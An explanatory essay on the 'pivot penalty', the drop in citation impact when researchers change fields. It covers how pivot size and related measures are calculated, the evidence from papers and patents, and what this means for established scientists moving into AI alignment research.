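# The pivot penalty: what happens when researchers change fields, and what it implies for scientists entering AI alignment

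## Changing fields and the study of scientific careers

Scientists change what they work on throughout their careers. A pivot is a new piece of work that departs from a researcher's earlier work. It can be small, as when a chemist turns to a different class of materials, or it can cross disciplines, as when a physicist takes up biology. A 2025 study of millions of papers and patents in *Nature* found that the average impact of new work falls as the size of the pivot grows, a pattern called the pivot penalty.

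Questions about what happens when researchers change fields belong to the science of science, which studies research itself through large databases of papers, patents, grants and careers. In *Science of science*, Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues say the field looks for the basic drivers of scientific progress and builds predictive models, in the hope of improving career paths, the evaluation of research organisations and the allocation of funding.

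Research on scientific careers uses bibliographic data. *SciSciNet* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) is an open collection of 134 million publications, with about 1.6 billion citation links. It also links papers to American research grants, to the patents and clinical trials that cite them, and to mentions in the news. Most of the records come from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021 and that an open successor, OpenAlex, has continued.

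In such a database a career is a list of papers under one name, and software has to decide which of several people called J. Wang wrote which paper. Lin and colleagues call this a major challenge, and 23% of their author records give only an initial for the first name. Errors are especially harmful to research on pivots, because merging two people creates a change of field that nobody made, and splitting one person in two hides a real one.

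### Ranking papers within their field and year

The usual measure of a paper's impact is the number of later papers that cite it. Raw counts can't be compared fairly across fields or years, because some fields produce more papers and longer reference lists than others, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) proposed dividing a paper's citations, *c*, by the average for its field and year, *c*₀, to get a relative score, *c*/*c*₀. Suppose the average biology paper of a given year has 40 citations and the average mathematics paper has 6. A biology paper with 60 citations then scores 1.5, and a mathematics paper with 12 scores 2, so the mathematics paper has done better relative to its field.

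Radicchi and colleagues found that after this division the citation distributions of different disciplines fell on a single curve. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested that claim on a large scale and rejected it as a general rule, since many fields have fairly similar distributions but quite a few do not. A score of 3 may therefore be rarer in one field than in another.

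Ranking papers by citations works whatever the shape of the citation distribution. An analyst sorts all the papers from one field and year by citations and records each paper's rank. Rankings are most often used to identify hit papers, which Lin and colleagues define as the 5% most cited in their field and year. The team also marks the top 1% and the top 10%.

By definition, about 5% of all papers are hits, with small deviations where papers tie. The hit rate of any group, meaning the share of its papers that are hits, can therefore be compared with 5%. If 1,000 papers that follow large pivots include 30 hits, their hit rate is 3%, and they are 40% less likely to be hits than papers in general. The hit rate is also steadier than average citations, which are easily skewed because citations are so unequal. One paper with 5,000 citations would raise the mean of that group by five but would count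 as only one hit.

Analysts still have to choose how long after publication to count citations and which field to assign each paper to. Lin and colleagues count citations over five and ten years. Since their data end in 2021, the five-year counts stop with papers from 2016 and the ten-year counts with papers from 2011, so evidence on lasting impact always lags behind current research by years. They sort papers into 19 broad fields and 292 subfields. A paper can belong to several, with a separate relative score in each, so a physicist's paper on a biological question may rank high among physics papers but only in the middle among biology papers.

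### What citations measure

*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, 2022) treats citation counts as a noisy indicator of the attention a researcher gets from peers, reflecting both the citing scientists' judgement of the work and their view of its author's standing. A fall in citations after a pivot can therefore mean that the work is worse, or that it is equally good but its author is not yet known in the new field.

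When defining research quality, academics tend to leave out citations and speak of rigour, originality and significance, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared reviewers' scores for papers at machine-learning conferences with the citations per month the papers later received, and found only a weak overlap in what drives the two. Topic popularity explains part of the gap, since a middling paper in a fashionable area can collect more citations than a better paper in a less popular one. The comparison covers only accepted papers with at least one citation, so it leaves out the weakest submissions, on which reviewers and readers probably agree most. It therefore likely understates the agreement across all papers, though neither measure can replace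 the other.

Several international statements on research assessment, including the San Francisco Declaration (DORA) and the Leiden Manifesto, call on institutions to use citation indicators with care. The more recent agreement of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment calls on them to rely mainly on peer judgement, supported by numbers. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) follows these principles and does not assume that citation impact equals quality. Everyday practice lags behind. In a 2024 Springer Nature survey of 3,827 researchers, reported in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, only 2% described exclusively qualitative assessments. A researcher who loses citations by changing fields may therefore have worse job and promotion prospects, even if their work is as good as before.

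### Comparisons and causes

Suppose someone wants to know whether coffee harms sleep. A raw comparison may find that coffee drinkers sleep an hour less than other people. But night-shift nurses and parents of small babies drink a lot of coffee, and they would sleep badly even without it.

A within-person comparison of coffee and sleep compares one person's sleep on nights after coffee with their sleep on other nights over several months. The person's job, temperament and mattress stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference. Things that vary from day to day still can, such as a work deadline, which may lead to both more coffee and less sleep.

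A natural experiment relies on an outside event that pushes some people and not others to change. For example, the coffee machine on the third floor of an office might break down for two weeks while the one on the fourth floor keeps working. People on the third floor then drink less coffee for a reason unrelated to their sleep, so if they begin to sleep better and their colleagues upstairs do not, drinking less coffee is a likely cause. The inference fails if the breakdown changed something else, for instance by sending the third floor home early. The conclusion also applies only to people who drank coffee from the machine.

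*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the 10% most productive scientists switched topics less often than scientists overall in the first dozen years of their careers, and more often in later years. The early pattern could mean that switching harms output. It could equally mean that young scientists switch because their topic bores them or is too hard to yield anything, in which case the low output came first.

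A within-person comparison of a researcher's papers controls for talent, training and other fixed differences between people, but not for the reasons for moving at a particular moment. Some researchers leave when their old line of work is yielding less, which would make the effect of moving look worse than it is. Others leave because they have found a promising opportunity, which would make the effect look better than it is. To separate the effect of moving from the reasons for it, an analyst needs an event that the researchers did not choose.

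### Accumulated knowledge and fresh eyes

Long before anyone measured pivots on a large scale, two lines of theory gave reasons to expect opposite results.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and the more they specialise, the more they need teammates who know the rest. In a large dataset of individual inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge, but age at first invention, to Jones's surprise, varied little between fields. Jones used the same mechanism to explain why productivity growth did not speed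 up in the twentieth century despite a vast increase in research effort.

Jones's work implies an added burden for people who change fields, though Jones did not study them. After reaching the edge of knowledge in one area, they must do so again in another, while competing with people who have worked there all along. Specialists also have a social advantage. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that researchers who keep to one subject join a community of people who know each other's work, which makes them easier to notice and cite.

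Their own evidence gives qualified support to specialising. They followed 29,197 biomedical researchers and compared each one's output across successive three-year periods. Being one standard deviation more specialised, roughly the gap between a typical researcher and one more specialised than five in six colleagues, was associated with about 25% more citations per paper. The gain reached 75% early in a career and shrank with age, but never turned negative. However, all of these researchers had published at least 100 papers, so the sample excludes people who specialised in an unproductive topic and then left research.

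In the same data, however, researchers who changed their topics more from one period to the next had greater impact afterwards. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think this is more likely because successful researchers are good at finding promising topics than because changing topics increased their impact. They also note that studies of individual papers point to a loss from sudden changes, and suggest that abrupt moves hurt in the short run, while never changing topics gradually reduces the rewards of specialisation.

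The forum post *against the burden of knowledge* disputes the idea of that burden, arguing that new discoveries often replace old knowledge, so newcomers need not learn what was replaced. Its main example is astronomy, where improving on Copernicus meant turning circular orbits into ellipses, and nobody needed the machinery of Ptolemy's older system to do that. The history is more complicated, since Copernicus kept some of that machinery and Kepler, who introduced the ellipses, knew the older models well. Still, the general point holds that how much a newcomer must learn depends on how much of a field's past is still in use. It should be less where a field is new or has just changed its foundations.

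The case for moving comes largely from the study of organisations. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploitation (refining and using what one already knows) from exploration (searching, experimenting and taking risks). Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably. As an organisation gets better at a familiar activity, the activity becomes more rewarding and the organisation does more of it, until it may be too good at an inferior activity to try a better one. An organisation that only explores also fares badly, because it collects undeveloped ideas and never becomes good at anything.

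March used a computer simulation to show why people who do not fit in can be useful. Fifty simulated people start with random beliefs about 30 features of the world, each of which can take one of two values. The organisation keeps a common code of accepted beliefs, which starts out blank. In each round, people adopt parts of the code, and the code moves towards the views of those who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. Over 80 runs, organisations ended up knowing most when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them. Slow learners help because the code can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from it, and fast learners soon come to match it.

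The simulation contains no data on real scientists and measures the knowledge of the whole organisation, so it bears more on whether science gains from people who arrive with other ideas than on whether those people do well. On this reading, March's and Jones's arguments are compatible, because pivots could hurt the researchers who make them and still benefit the fields they enter. The arguments conflict more over the best work. March observed that exploration and exploitation differ in how widely their returns vary as well as in their average. If pivots are gambles in this sense, the papers that follow them could get fewer citations on average and still include more than their share of hits. If what matters is the knowledge that pivoting researchers lack, hits should become rarer too. There is separate evidence that [outsiders](#) sometimes make discoveries that insiders miss, but people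 can remember a few famous outsiders and forget the many who failed.

### Scientists who move into AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because a system that learns to maximise a score can find ways of raising it that nobody wanted. The field is young and few universities have trained people in it from the start, so many of its researchers come from other fields. Its problems also resemble ones that other disciplines have long worked on. Neuroscientists infer what a network does from the activity of its parts, economists study how to get good behaviour from an agent who knows more than the person giving the orders, and philosophers ask what it means to intend something. Concern about the harm that powerful AI systems could do also motivates scientists to move, including established scientists with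 a substantial publication record elsewhere. For most of them the move would be a large pivot, away from familiar literature and colleagues. Whether they should make it depends partly on how much impact they should expect to lose, and for how long.

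## How the distance of a move is measured

The impact a scientist should expect to lose by changing fields depends on how far they move, so analysts need a measure of distance that they can calculate for millions of people. They can use the references in research papers, because almost every paper cites earlier work, and the journals it cites give a fair idea of the knowledge its authors drew on. Job titles and departments are little help, because a biologist can change subject completely while keeping the same title and department.

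### Pivot size

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, the *Nature* study that described the pivot penalty, compare the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years. They count how often each journal appears in the two sets of references. This gives two lists of numbers, or vectors: *p* for the past work and *n* for the new paper. The formula is:

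pivot size = 1 − (*p* · *n*) / (‖*p*‖ × ‖*n*‖)

The numerator is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, which makes the pivot size 0. If the two sets of references have no journal in common, the cosine is 0 and the pivot size is 1.

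Suppose a researcher's papers from the past three years cite journal A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. The new paper cites B 10 times and an unfamiliar journal, D, 30 times. Only B appears in both lists, so the dot product is 30 × 10 = 300. The lengths of the two citation vectors are √4,600, or about 67.8, and √1,000, or about 31.6. The cosine is 300 / (67.8 × 31.6), or about 0.14, and the pivot size is one minus the cosine, or about 0.86.

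The researcher then writes a second paper with exactly the same references. The record now includes the first paper, which brings it to A 60, B 40, C 10 and D 30, and the pivot size falls to about 0.48. A third such paper scores about 0.27. Once the papers from before the move are more than three years old, they drop out of the record, and a new paper with the same references scores 0.

Pivot size is therefore measured for each paper, so a scientist who changes fields for good produces some high-scoring papers and then a run of low-scoring ones. A scientist who returns to their old subject after four years away also gets a high score, even though they know the work well.

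The length of a researcher's record also affects how later papers score. If the researcher in the example had ten times as many past citations, in the same proportions, the first new paper would still score 0.86, but the second would score 0.81 instead of 0.48, because one more paper barely changes a long record. An established scientist's papers can therefore keep counting as large pivots for longer than the same papers by a junior colleague.

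Hill and colleagues calculated pivot sizes for 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, leaving out papers with fewer than five references and authors with fewer than five works. They usually average the pivot sizes of a paper's authors, so a paper by one newcomer at 0.9 and two specialists at 0.3 gets 0.5.

They illustrate the scale with three authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020:

| Pivot size | Paper in 2020 | Examples of earlier work |
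|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Modelling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19 | Concentration of crime; statistical models of urban crime |
| 0.51 | Whether a vaccine candidate would match the variants in circulation | Immune responses to HIV and influenza |
| 0.18 | A better way to isolate the virus using a particular type of cell | A related coronavirus in Ethiopian camels; bat viruses |

The order is sensible, but the top score probably exaggerates how much the first author had to learn. Some statistical models of crime assume that one burglary makes another nearby more likely, much as infections spread, and another of the author's recent papers dealt with viral processes on networks. The author could have reused familiar methods while citing almost entirely different journals, and a measure based on cited journals cannot show how much of a skill carries over. *The impact of switching research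 fields* (Berkowitz, 2021) describes a similar case, that of Karissa Sanbonmatsu, who trained in plasma physics, became a structural biologist, and credits the change to transferable skills.

Hill and colleagues also compared pivot size with a simpler measure, whether a paper falls in one of 22 broad fields that is new to its author. Average pivot size is about 0.5 for papers in a field the author has worked in before and about 0.7 for papers in a new one. Researchers evidently change their sources a good deal without leaving their field, so a score of 0.5 is ordinary and does not mean that someone is halfway to another discipline.

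For patents, Hill and colleagues use technology codes instead of journals. Patent offices assign these codes to each invention, and they compare the codes of the patents an inventor cites now with those of the patents the inventor cited before. The codes come in five levels of detail, from nine broad sections to 210,347 narrow subgroups. Pivots look smaller when measured with broader codes. An inventor who switches from one kind of moulding machine to another may have moved at the narrowest level but not at the broadest.

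A paper's score depends on whether it is calculated from journals or fields. When Hill and colleagues replaced 40,225 journals with 154 fields, only 5% of papers scored above 0.5. A score of 0.6 based on journals is a much smaller move than a 0.6 based on fields. Hill and colleagues prefer journals because the scores spread over a wider range and because databases often assign papers to the wrong field. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the study, lists the choice of journals among its concerns, but Hill and colleagues find a pivot penalty with either method.

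### Topic clusters, subject codes and text

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* identifies a scientist's topics from their own papers. It links two papers if they share at least one reference, then uses software to find clusters of closely linked papers. Each cluster of more than two papers counts as a topic. The switching probability is the chance that a scientist's next paper belongs to a different topic from the last one. The method needs no subject labels, so it can work in any discipline, but it needs long publication records. The main analysis covers 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. The method does not measure the distance between topics, so a switch to a neighbouring topic counts as much as a switch to a remote one.

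In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021) use the subject codes that physics journals attach to their papers, which divide physics into 67 topics. For each of 14,726 physicists, they average the codes of the first eight papers and of the last eight. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between these two averages. It compares the two ends of a career, whereas pivot size compares one paper with what came just before it.

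Yu and colleagues use two imaginary careers to show how much their measure can differ from the switching probability. One scientist writes eight papers on topic A and then eight on topic B. The other alternates between A and B for 16 papers. The table adds pivot size, using the version that counts all earlier work and assuming the two topics share no journals.

| Measure | Eight papers on A, then eight on B | A and B in alternation |
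|---|---|---|
| Switches between consecutive papers | 1 out of 15 | 15 out of 15 |
| Change between first and last eight papers | 1 | 0 |
| Pivot size of the 9th paper | 1 | 0.29 |
| Pivot size of the 16th paper | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The first scientist hardly moves by one measure and moves completely by another. In real data, Yu and colleagues also found no correlation between their measure and the switching probability.

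This helps explain why studies of changing topics can seem to contradict each other. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most cited physicists switched less than others. Yu and colleagues found that physicists who made larger changes of direction gained more citations relative to their own early work. Both can be true, since someone can move a long way in a single switch.

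The second finding also depends on which researchers remain in the data. A physicist gets a high score only if most of their last eight papers are in the new area. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people who tried a new field but didn't publish enough there. Pivot size includes more of these attempts because it requires only one paper in the new field. Someone using Yu and colleagues' result to decide whether to move would therefore be looking mostly at moves that succeeded.

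Another approach compares the text of a researcher's papers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026), a study of how machine-learning researchers responded to the rise of deep learning, uses a program called SPECTER2 to turn titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, known as embeddings. Texts with similar content get similar lists. For each year, the study compares a researcher's papers with their earlier ones and scores persistence from 0 to 100, where a low score means a large change.

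Larger collections of text tend to look more similar to other texts, whatever the topic. Bao and colleagues therefore draw random samples so that both sides of the comparison contain the same number of papers, repeat this 1,000 times and average the results. A version that uses only the previous five years gives similar scores, with a correlation of 0.87.

Text comparison can pick up changes of method that subject codes miss. If a researcher starts using deep learning on a problem they used to tackle in another way, the persistence score falls, even though the subject is the same. However, the score covers only papers from two conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, so a physicist's earlier papers in physics journals would not affect it.

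All of these measures need a publication record, which many people at the start of a career don't have. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each applicant's previous degree with the programme they applied to, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one American university. It measures distance in three ways: whether the two subjects differ, how different the language of their research abstracts is, and how rarely applicants from one subject apply to the other.

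The three measures produced similar results. An average pivot was associated with a chance of admission that was lower by 1.09 percentage points using the yes-or-no measure, 0.80 using the language measure and 0.87 using the measure based on applicants' behaviour. The measures can still differ on particular moves. The language measure places physics to astronomy among the larger pivots, though physics is a normal route into astronomy.

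### Specialisation and experience

A researcher can also be new to a topic in two senses, which Alnor (2026) distinguishes in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*. They may have low specialisation, meaning that the topic makes up a small share of their past work, or low experience, meaning that they have done little work on it, regardless of what else they have done. Both measures can also be applied to teams.

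Let *a* be the vector of topics in the past work and *b* the vector of topics in the new paper. In their simple forms, the two measures are:

specialisation = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

experience = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Specialisation is the same cosine that Hill and colleagues subtract from 1, with topics in place of journals. Its formula differs from the one for experience only in dividing by ‖*a*‖, the length of the vector for the past record. This division keeps specialisation between 0 and 1 and makes it fall whenever someone works on other topics. Experience has no upper limit, and other work does not reduce it.

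Alnor gives the example of a postdoc with five papers, all on heart transplantation, and a professor with 50, half of them on the same topic. For a new paper on heart transplantation, the postdoc has a specialisation of 1 and an experience of 5. If the professor's other 25 papers are spread evenly over five unrelated topics, the professor has a specialisation of about 0.91 and an experience of 25.

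The contrast is sharper for someone who has changed fields. A scientist with 200 papers in an old subject and ten in a new one has the same experience in the new subject, 10, as a recent graduate whose ten papers are all in it. But the graduate's specialisation is 1, while the older scientist's is about 0.05. Alnor argues that skill and reputation in a topic come from the amount of work done on it, and found that experience predicted highly cited papers in biomedicine better than specialisation did.

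Alnor's actual measures are more detailed. They use more than 30,000 medical subject terms, give extra weight to a paper's main terms and to rare ones, and allow partial credit for related terms such as "heart arrest" and "heart diseases". They also add up the past work of the whole team. A newcomer who writes with three specialists therefore counts as part of an experienced team, whereas Hill and colleagues average the members' pivots, so the newcomer's large pivot still raises the paper's score.

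### Errors in names and authorship

If a database merges the records of different researchers, it can show pivots that never happened, and these would tend to be very large. Hill and colleagues therefore checked ten authors by hand, half of them with very common names, who each had a 2020 paper that scored above 0.95. All ten papers appeared on the authors' own CVs or public profiles. So did 141 of the 148 other papers that the database listed for them over the previous three years. The remaining seven were in Chinese-language journals that the available profiles did not cover.

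Ten authors are a small sample. Even if one in five very high scores came from a merged name, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 11% of the time. The check can also detect only merged records, not careers that the database has split in two. A broader test is more convincing on merged names. Among 1.3 million papers from 2010, authors with common surnames had much the same average pivot size as authors with rare ones.

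To remove such errors, Yu and colleagues left out author profiles whose topics were so varied that each profile probably combined several people. That rule would also exclude any real physicist who had worked on an unusually wide range of subjects.

Hill and colleagues also count every paper with a person's name on it as part of that person's work, whatever they contributed. A statistician who runs one analysis for a cancer trial is assigned the same pivot size as if they had spent years becoming a cancer researcher. Alnor notes a similar weakness in all measures that use publication records, including Alnor's own, because some authors contribute little or nothing. This may make the pivot penalty look smaller than it is for people who really change fields, since specialists often lead the papers to which outsiders make minor contributions.

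### Computer science and AI alignment

Pivot size is a less reliable measure in computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who cites the same conference every year appears to cite a new journal each time.

Measured pivot size can be much larger when a database treats each yearly volume of a conference as a separate journal. Suppose a machine-learning researcher's recent papers cite only one conference, with 30 citations to its 2017 volume, 30 to the 2018 volume and 40 to the 2019 volume. Their next paper cites the 2019 volume 10 times and the new 2020 volume 20 times. That paper's pivot size is about 0.69, roughly the average for a scientist entering a new broad field. If the database treated the conference as a single journal, the pivot size would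 be 0.

Hill and colleagues found that impact fell as pivot size rose in 93.5% of the 153 fields they examined. Ten small fields, which together had 0.18% of papers, showed the opposite. The three largest of these ten were distributed computing, computer hardware, and a category for other information and computing sciences. Hill and colleagues suggest that conference volumes may be responsible, because they artificially raise pivot sizes and often contain influential new work. This is plausible but probably incomplete, since the larger computing fields also rely on conferences and show the usual penalty. The strongest exception with a substantial number of papers was visual arts and crafts, where researchers often publish and cite books.

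Alignment research probably has the same problem, along with others of its own. *Whose Safety?* (2026) studied published research on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, by searching ten major venues, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers often release work first on preprint servers such as arXiv, and that online forums, including LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, are central to parts of the community.

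Preprints could make a move look smaller than it is. Hill and colleagues' data record a preprint series as a publishing venue. If all of arXiv counts as one venue, a physicist who usually cites physics preprints and then cites alignment preprints on arXiv would seem to have hardly moved. Earlier forum writing could make a move look more sudden than it is. The database covers formal publications and preprints, so if someone writes about alignment on a forum for two years before publishing a paper, that paper would look like the start of the move.

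Pivot size is therefore least reliable for the moves that matter most to scientists considering alignment. It may overstate the distance for a computer scientist and understate it for a physicist. Text embeddings would avoid the problem with venues if the analyst included each person's papers from both the old and new fields.

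## How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues estimated the penalty from 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Their data end in 2020, so every paper had at least five years to collect citations. They sorted the papers by pivot size into 20 groups of about 1.3 million each and calculated each group's hit rate. The hit rate was 2.2% in the group with the largest pivots, less than a third of the 7.4% in the group with the smallest. The rate for all papers was 5%.

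The penalty also applies to moderate moves. Among papers from 2010, each 0.1 increase in pivot size was associated with a hit rate about 0.7 percentage points lower.

Pivot size is still a poor predictor of whether any one paper becomes a hit. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 92.6% miss the top 5%, compared with 97.8% of those with the largest. Among the 2010 papers, pivot size accounts for only 0.6% of the variation in which ones became hits. A low figure is normal for a rare outcome that depends on many things.

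Hill and colleagues measured the penalty for inventors using 1.72 million American patents from 1980 to 2015. They counted a patent as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited of its year and technology class. They excluded continuations, which are follow-up filings so similar to an inventor's earlier patent that they would all look like tiny pivots. The hit rate fell from 8.0% for the smallest pivots to 3.8% for the largest, a drop of roughly half, compared with about 70% for papers.

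The two declines aren't measured on the same scale, because pivot size for patents depends on technology codes. The gap between small and large pivots is narrowest when Hill and colleagues use the nine broadest codes and widest when they use the most detailed ones. Inventors also make many very small and very large pivots and fewer moderate ones. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because companies often choose their inventors' projects, telling one team to continue an existing line of work and another to start a new one. If so, the patent figures include many moves the inventors did not choose.

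### Other ways of counting citations

Hit rates describe only the top 5% of papers, so Hill and colleagues also compared average citations and average ranks. The gap remained wide on both measures.

| Measure | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Hit rate of patents | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Average citations of papers, relative to field and year | about 30% above average | about 55% below average |
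| Average citation rank of papers in their field and year | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |

The penalty looks smaller in the ranks than in the hit rates. On average, a paper with a very large pivot still outranks more than a third of the papers from its field and year.

Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years. The Unjournal's evaluator listed the timing of rewards among the alternative explanations for the penalty, since unfamiliar work might take longer to win recognition. If that were the whole explanation, the penalty should shrink as papers get more time. Some work may take more than ten years to be recognized, but a great deal of it would have to do so to close a gap of this size.

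Another possibility is that researchers write less substantial pieces, such as short comments, when they move away from their usual subject. Hill and colleagues tested this by raising the minimum number of references a paper needed to be included. The slope barely changed. Among 2010 papers with at least five references, the fitted hit rate falls from 9.1% at a pivot size of 0 to 2.2% at a pivot size of 1. Among those with at least 50 references, it falls from 15.1% to 8.1%.

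The loss is about seven percentage points in both cases, but that is a 46% drop for papers with long reference lists and a 76% drop in the other case. Even at the largest pivot size, papers with long reference lists do better than the average paper, probably partly because review articles have long reference lists and attract many citations. Newcomers who have read widely in their new field may also cite more, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

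### Comparing a researcher's papers with each other

The raw figures compare papers by different people. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the smallest pivots had a hit rate about 2.1 percentage points above that person's other work, and the largest pivots about 1.8 points below it. The gap is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 in the raw figures.

The gap narrows because researchers who often make large pivots tend to have fewer hits whatever they work on. Suppose one group of researchers writes 800 papers with small pivots, of which 8% are hits, and 200 with large pivots, of which 4% are hits. Another group writes 200 papers with small pivots, of which 5% are hits, and 800 with large pivots, of which 1% are hits. In each group, a large pivot lowers the hit rate by four points. Across both groups, small-pivot papers have a hit rate of 7.4% and large-pivot papers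 1.6%, a gap of 5.8 points. The extra 1.8 points arise because the less successful group wrote most of the large-pivot papers.

In two regressions by Hill and colleagues, differences between people account for about a third to nearly half of the raw pivot penalty. For papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who published repeatedly in the same journals, the hit rate is 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot size of 1 than at a pivot size of 0 in the raw data, and 4.1 points lower within the same person's work. For papers from 2010 alone, the gap is 7.8 points in the raw data and 5.3 within the same person's work. Because the 5.3-point gap comes from comparing papers that a person published in the same year, a gradual decline over a career cannot explain it.

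The within-person figure is the better guide for a scientist who wants to know what to expect from a move. If 5% of a scientist's papers are normally hits and the average loss of 1.8 percentage points applies, they should expect a hit rate of about 3.2% from very large pivots. The within-person figure doesn't prove that moving causes the loss, and outside events such as retractions and the COVID-19 pandemic provide better evidence on that question.

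### Whether large pivots are good gambles

A lower average would matter less if large pivots usually failed but occasionally produced something extraordinary, as March's work suggests. Papers with large pivots would then be unusually common among both the least and the most cited papers.

Hill and colleagues compared the 10% of papers with the largest pivots to the 10% with the smallest. Among the least cited 10% of papers in a field and year, large pivots were almost twice as common as small ones. Among the most cited 10%, small pivots were almost three times as common as large ones.

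With a large pivot, the chance of an extraordinary success falls by a larger proportion than the chance of an ordinary hit. The largest pivots appear 69% less often among the top 1% of papers than their share of all papers would predict, and 73% less often among the top 0.1%. Out of 10,000 papers with the largest pivots, about 31 reach the top 1% and about three reach the top 0.1%. If pivot size made no difference, 100 would reach the top 1% and ten would reach the top 0.1%.

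Many large pivots still succeed. A hit rate of 2.2% among 1.3 million papers is about 28,000 hits, and several hundred of the papers with the largest pivots are in the top 0.1%. It is therefore easy to find scientists who moved a long way and wrote a famous paper, even though the odds were against each of them.

One weakness of this test is that it applies to single papers. If a chemist moves into neuroscience and writes a celebrated paper there ten years later, that paper counts as a small pivot, so the rewards of a risky move could show up among the small pivots. Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work, which would count the chemist's paper as a larger pivot, and they still found a penalty. But neither version adds up everything researchers went on to do after a move.

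### Publication, practical use and market value

Hill and colleagues also examined outcomes that don't rely on citations from other scientists.

Hill and colleagues took 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from 2015 to 2018 and checked which were later published. Virtually all of those with the smallest pivots were, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest, a difference of 35%. The hit rates above cover only published papers. If a third of the papers with the largest pivots are never published, their hit rate falls from 2.2% to about 1.4%, and the smallest pivots are then about five times as likely to produce a hit. Hill and colleagues write that counting unpublished papers lowers the hit rate of the largest pivots by about two-thirds, but their own formula gives about one-third.

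These figures may exaggerate the difference somewhat. The study's publication data end in 2020, so a preprint from late 2018 had only about two years to appear in a journal. If journals take longer over papers by newcomers, some of the unpublished papers were delayed rather than rejected. Preprints were much more common in some disciplines than in others, so the 35% may not apply to all of science.

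A citation in a patent suggests that someone has found a practical use for the research. US patents were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots. They also cited papers with very small pivots less often than papers with somewhat larger ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. Most of this anomaly disappeared when Hill and colleagues allowed for each paper's field, because patents cite some fields, such as nanotechnology, far more often than others, such as astrophysics.

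For patents themselves, the team used estimates of market value, which economists derive from the change in a company's share price on the day it receives a patent. These estimates exist only for companies listed on a stock exchange, which left 802,000 patents. The patents with the largest pivots were worth 29% less. Investors have no reason to follow inventors' citation habits, so this result makes it less likely that the penalty comes only from those habits. But investors may also undervalue a company's ventures into unfamiliar technology.

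### Differences between fields and over time

Hill and colleagues found the penalty in 93.5% of scientific fields and in 91.3% of 127 patent classes. When they combined the scientific fields into seven large groups, including the medical sciences, engineering and the humanities, the penalty varied in size but was substantial in every group.

The penalty has also grown over the past five decades. Hill and colleagues found that the relationship between pivot size and impact had become more negative in 88.2% of scientific fields and 76.4% of patent classes. General growth in citations cannot explain this, because hit rates are measured relative to each field and year.

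The Unjournal's evaluator suggested that changes in journals' preferences might instead explain why the penalty has steepened. If editors have become less willing to accept work by outsiders, papers with large pivots may now end up in less prominent journals. That could explain part of the trend in science, but journals do not decide which patents are granted, and the penalty for patents has also steepened, whichever level of technology code Hill and colleagues use. The trend fits better with Jones's argument that the burden of knowledge is growing, which would make moving harder over time for both scientists and inventors.

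Because of this trend, an average over 1970 to 2015 probably understates the penalty that researchers face now.

### What a change of broad field costs

Pivot size, which is measured from 0 to 1, typically rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7 when a paper is in a new broad field. Hill and colleagues found that, in recent periods, this rise has been associated with a fall of about two percentage points in the hit rate. Since the average hit rate is 5%, a paper in a new broad field is about 40% less likely to be a hit.

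Hill and colleagues calculated the 40% figure by combining two averages, without directly counting the hits among papers in new fields. The result depends on the slope used. The 2010 drop of 0.7 points for each 0.1 of pivot size would give a loss of about 1.4 points, or 27%. The within-person slope for the same year would give a loss of just over one point, or about 21%. For a typical paper in a new field, 40% is therefore towards the high end of what the study supports.

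This estimate of the penalty may be too low for a scientist who leaves their old subject completely. The average pivot score of 0.7 includes many papers whose authors kept citing much of their usual literature, and some on which the newcomer played a minor part. A scientist who moves to a subject with entirely different journals will score much closer to 1 on their first papers. The group with the largest pivots has a hit rate 56% below the average.

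### Lost output among Fields medallists

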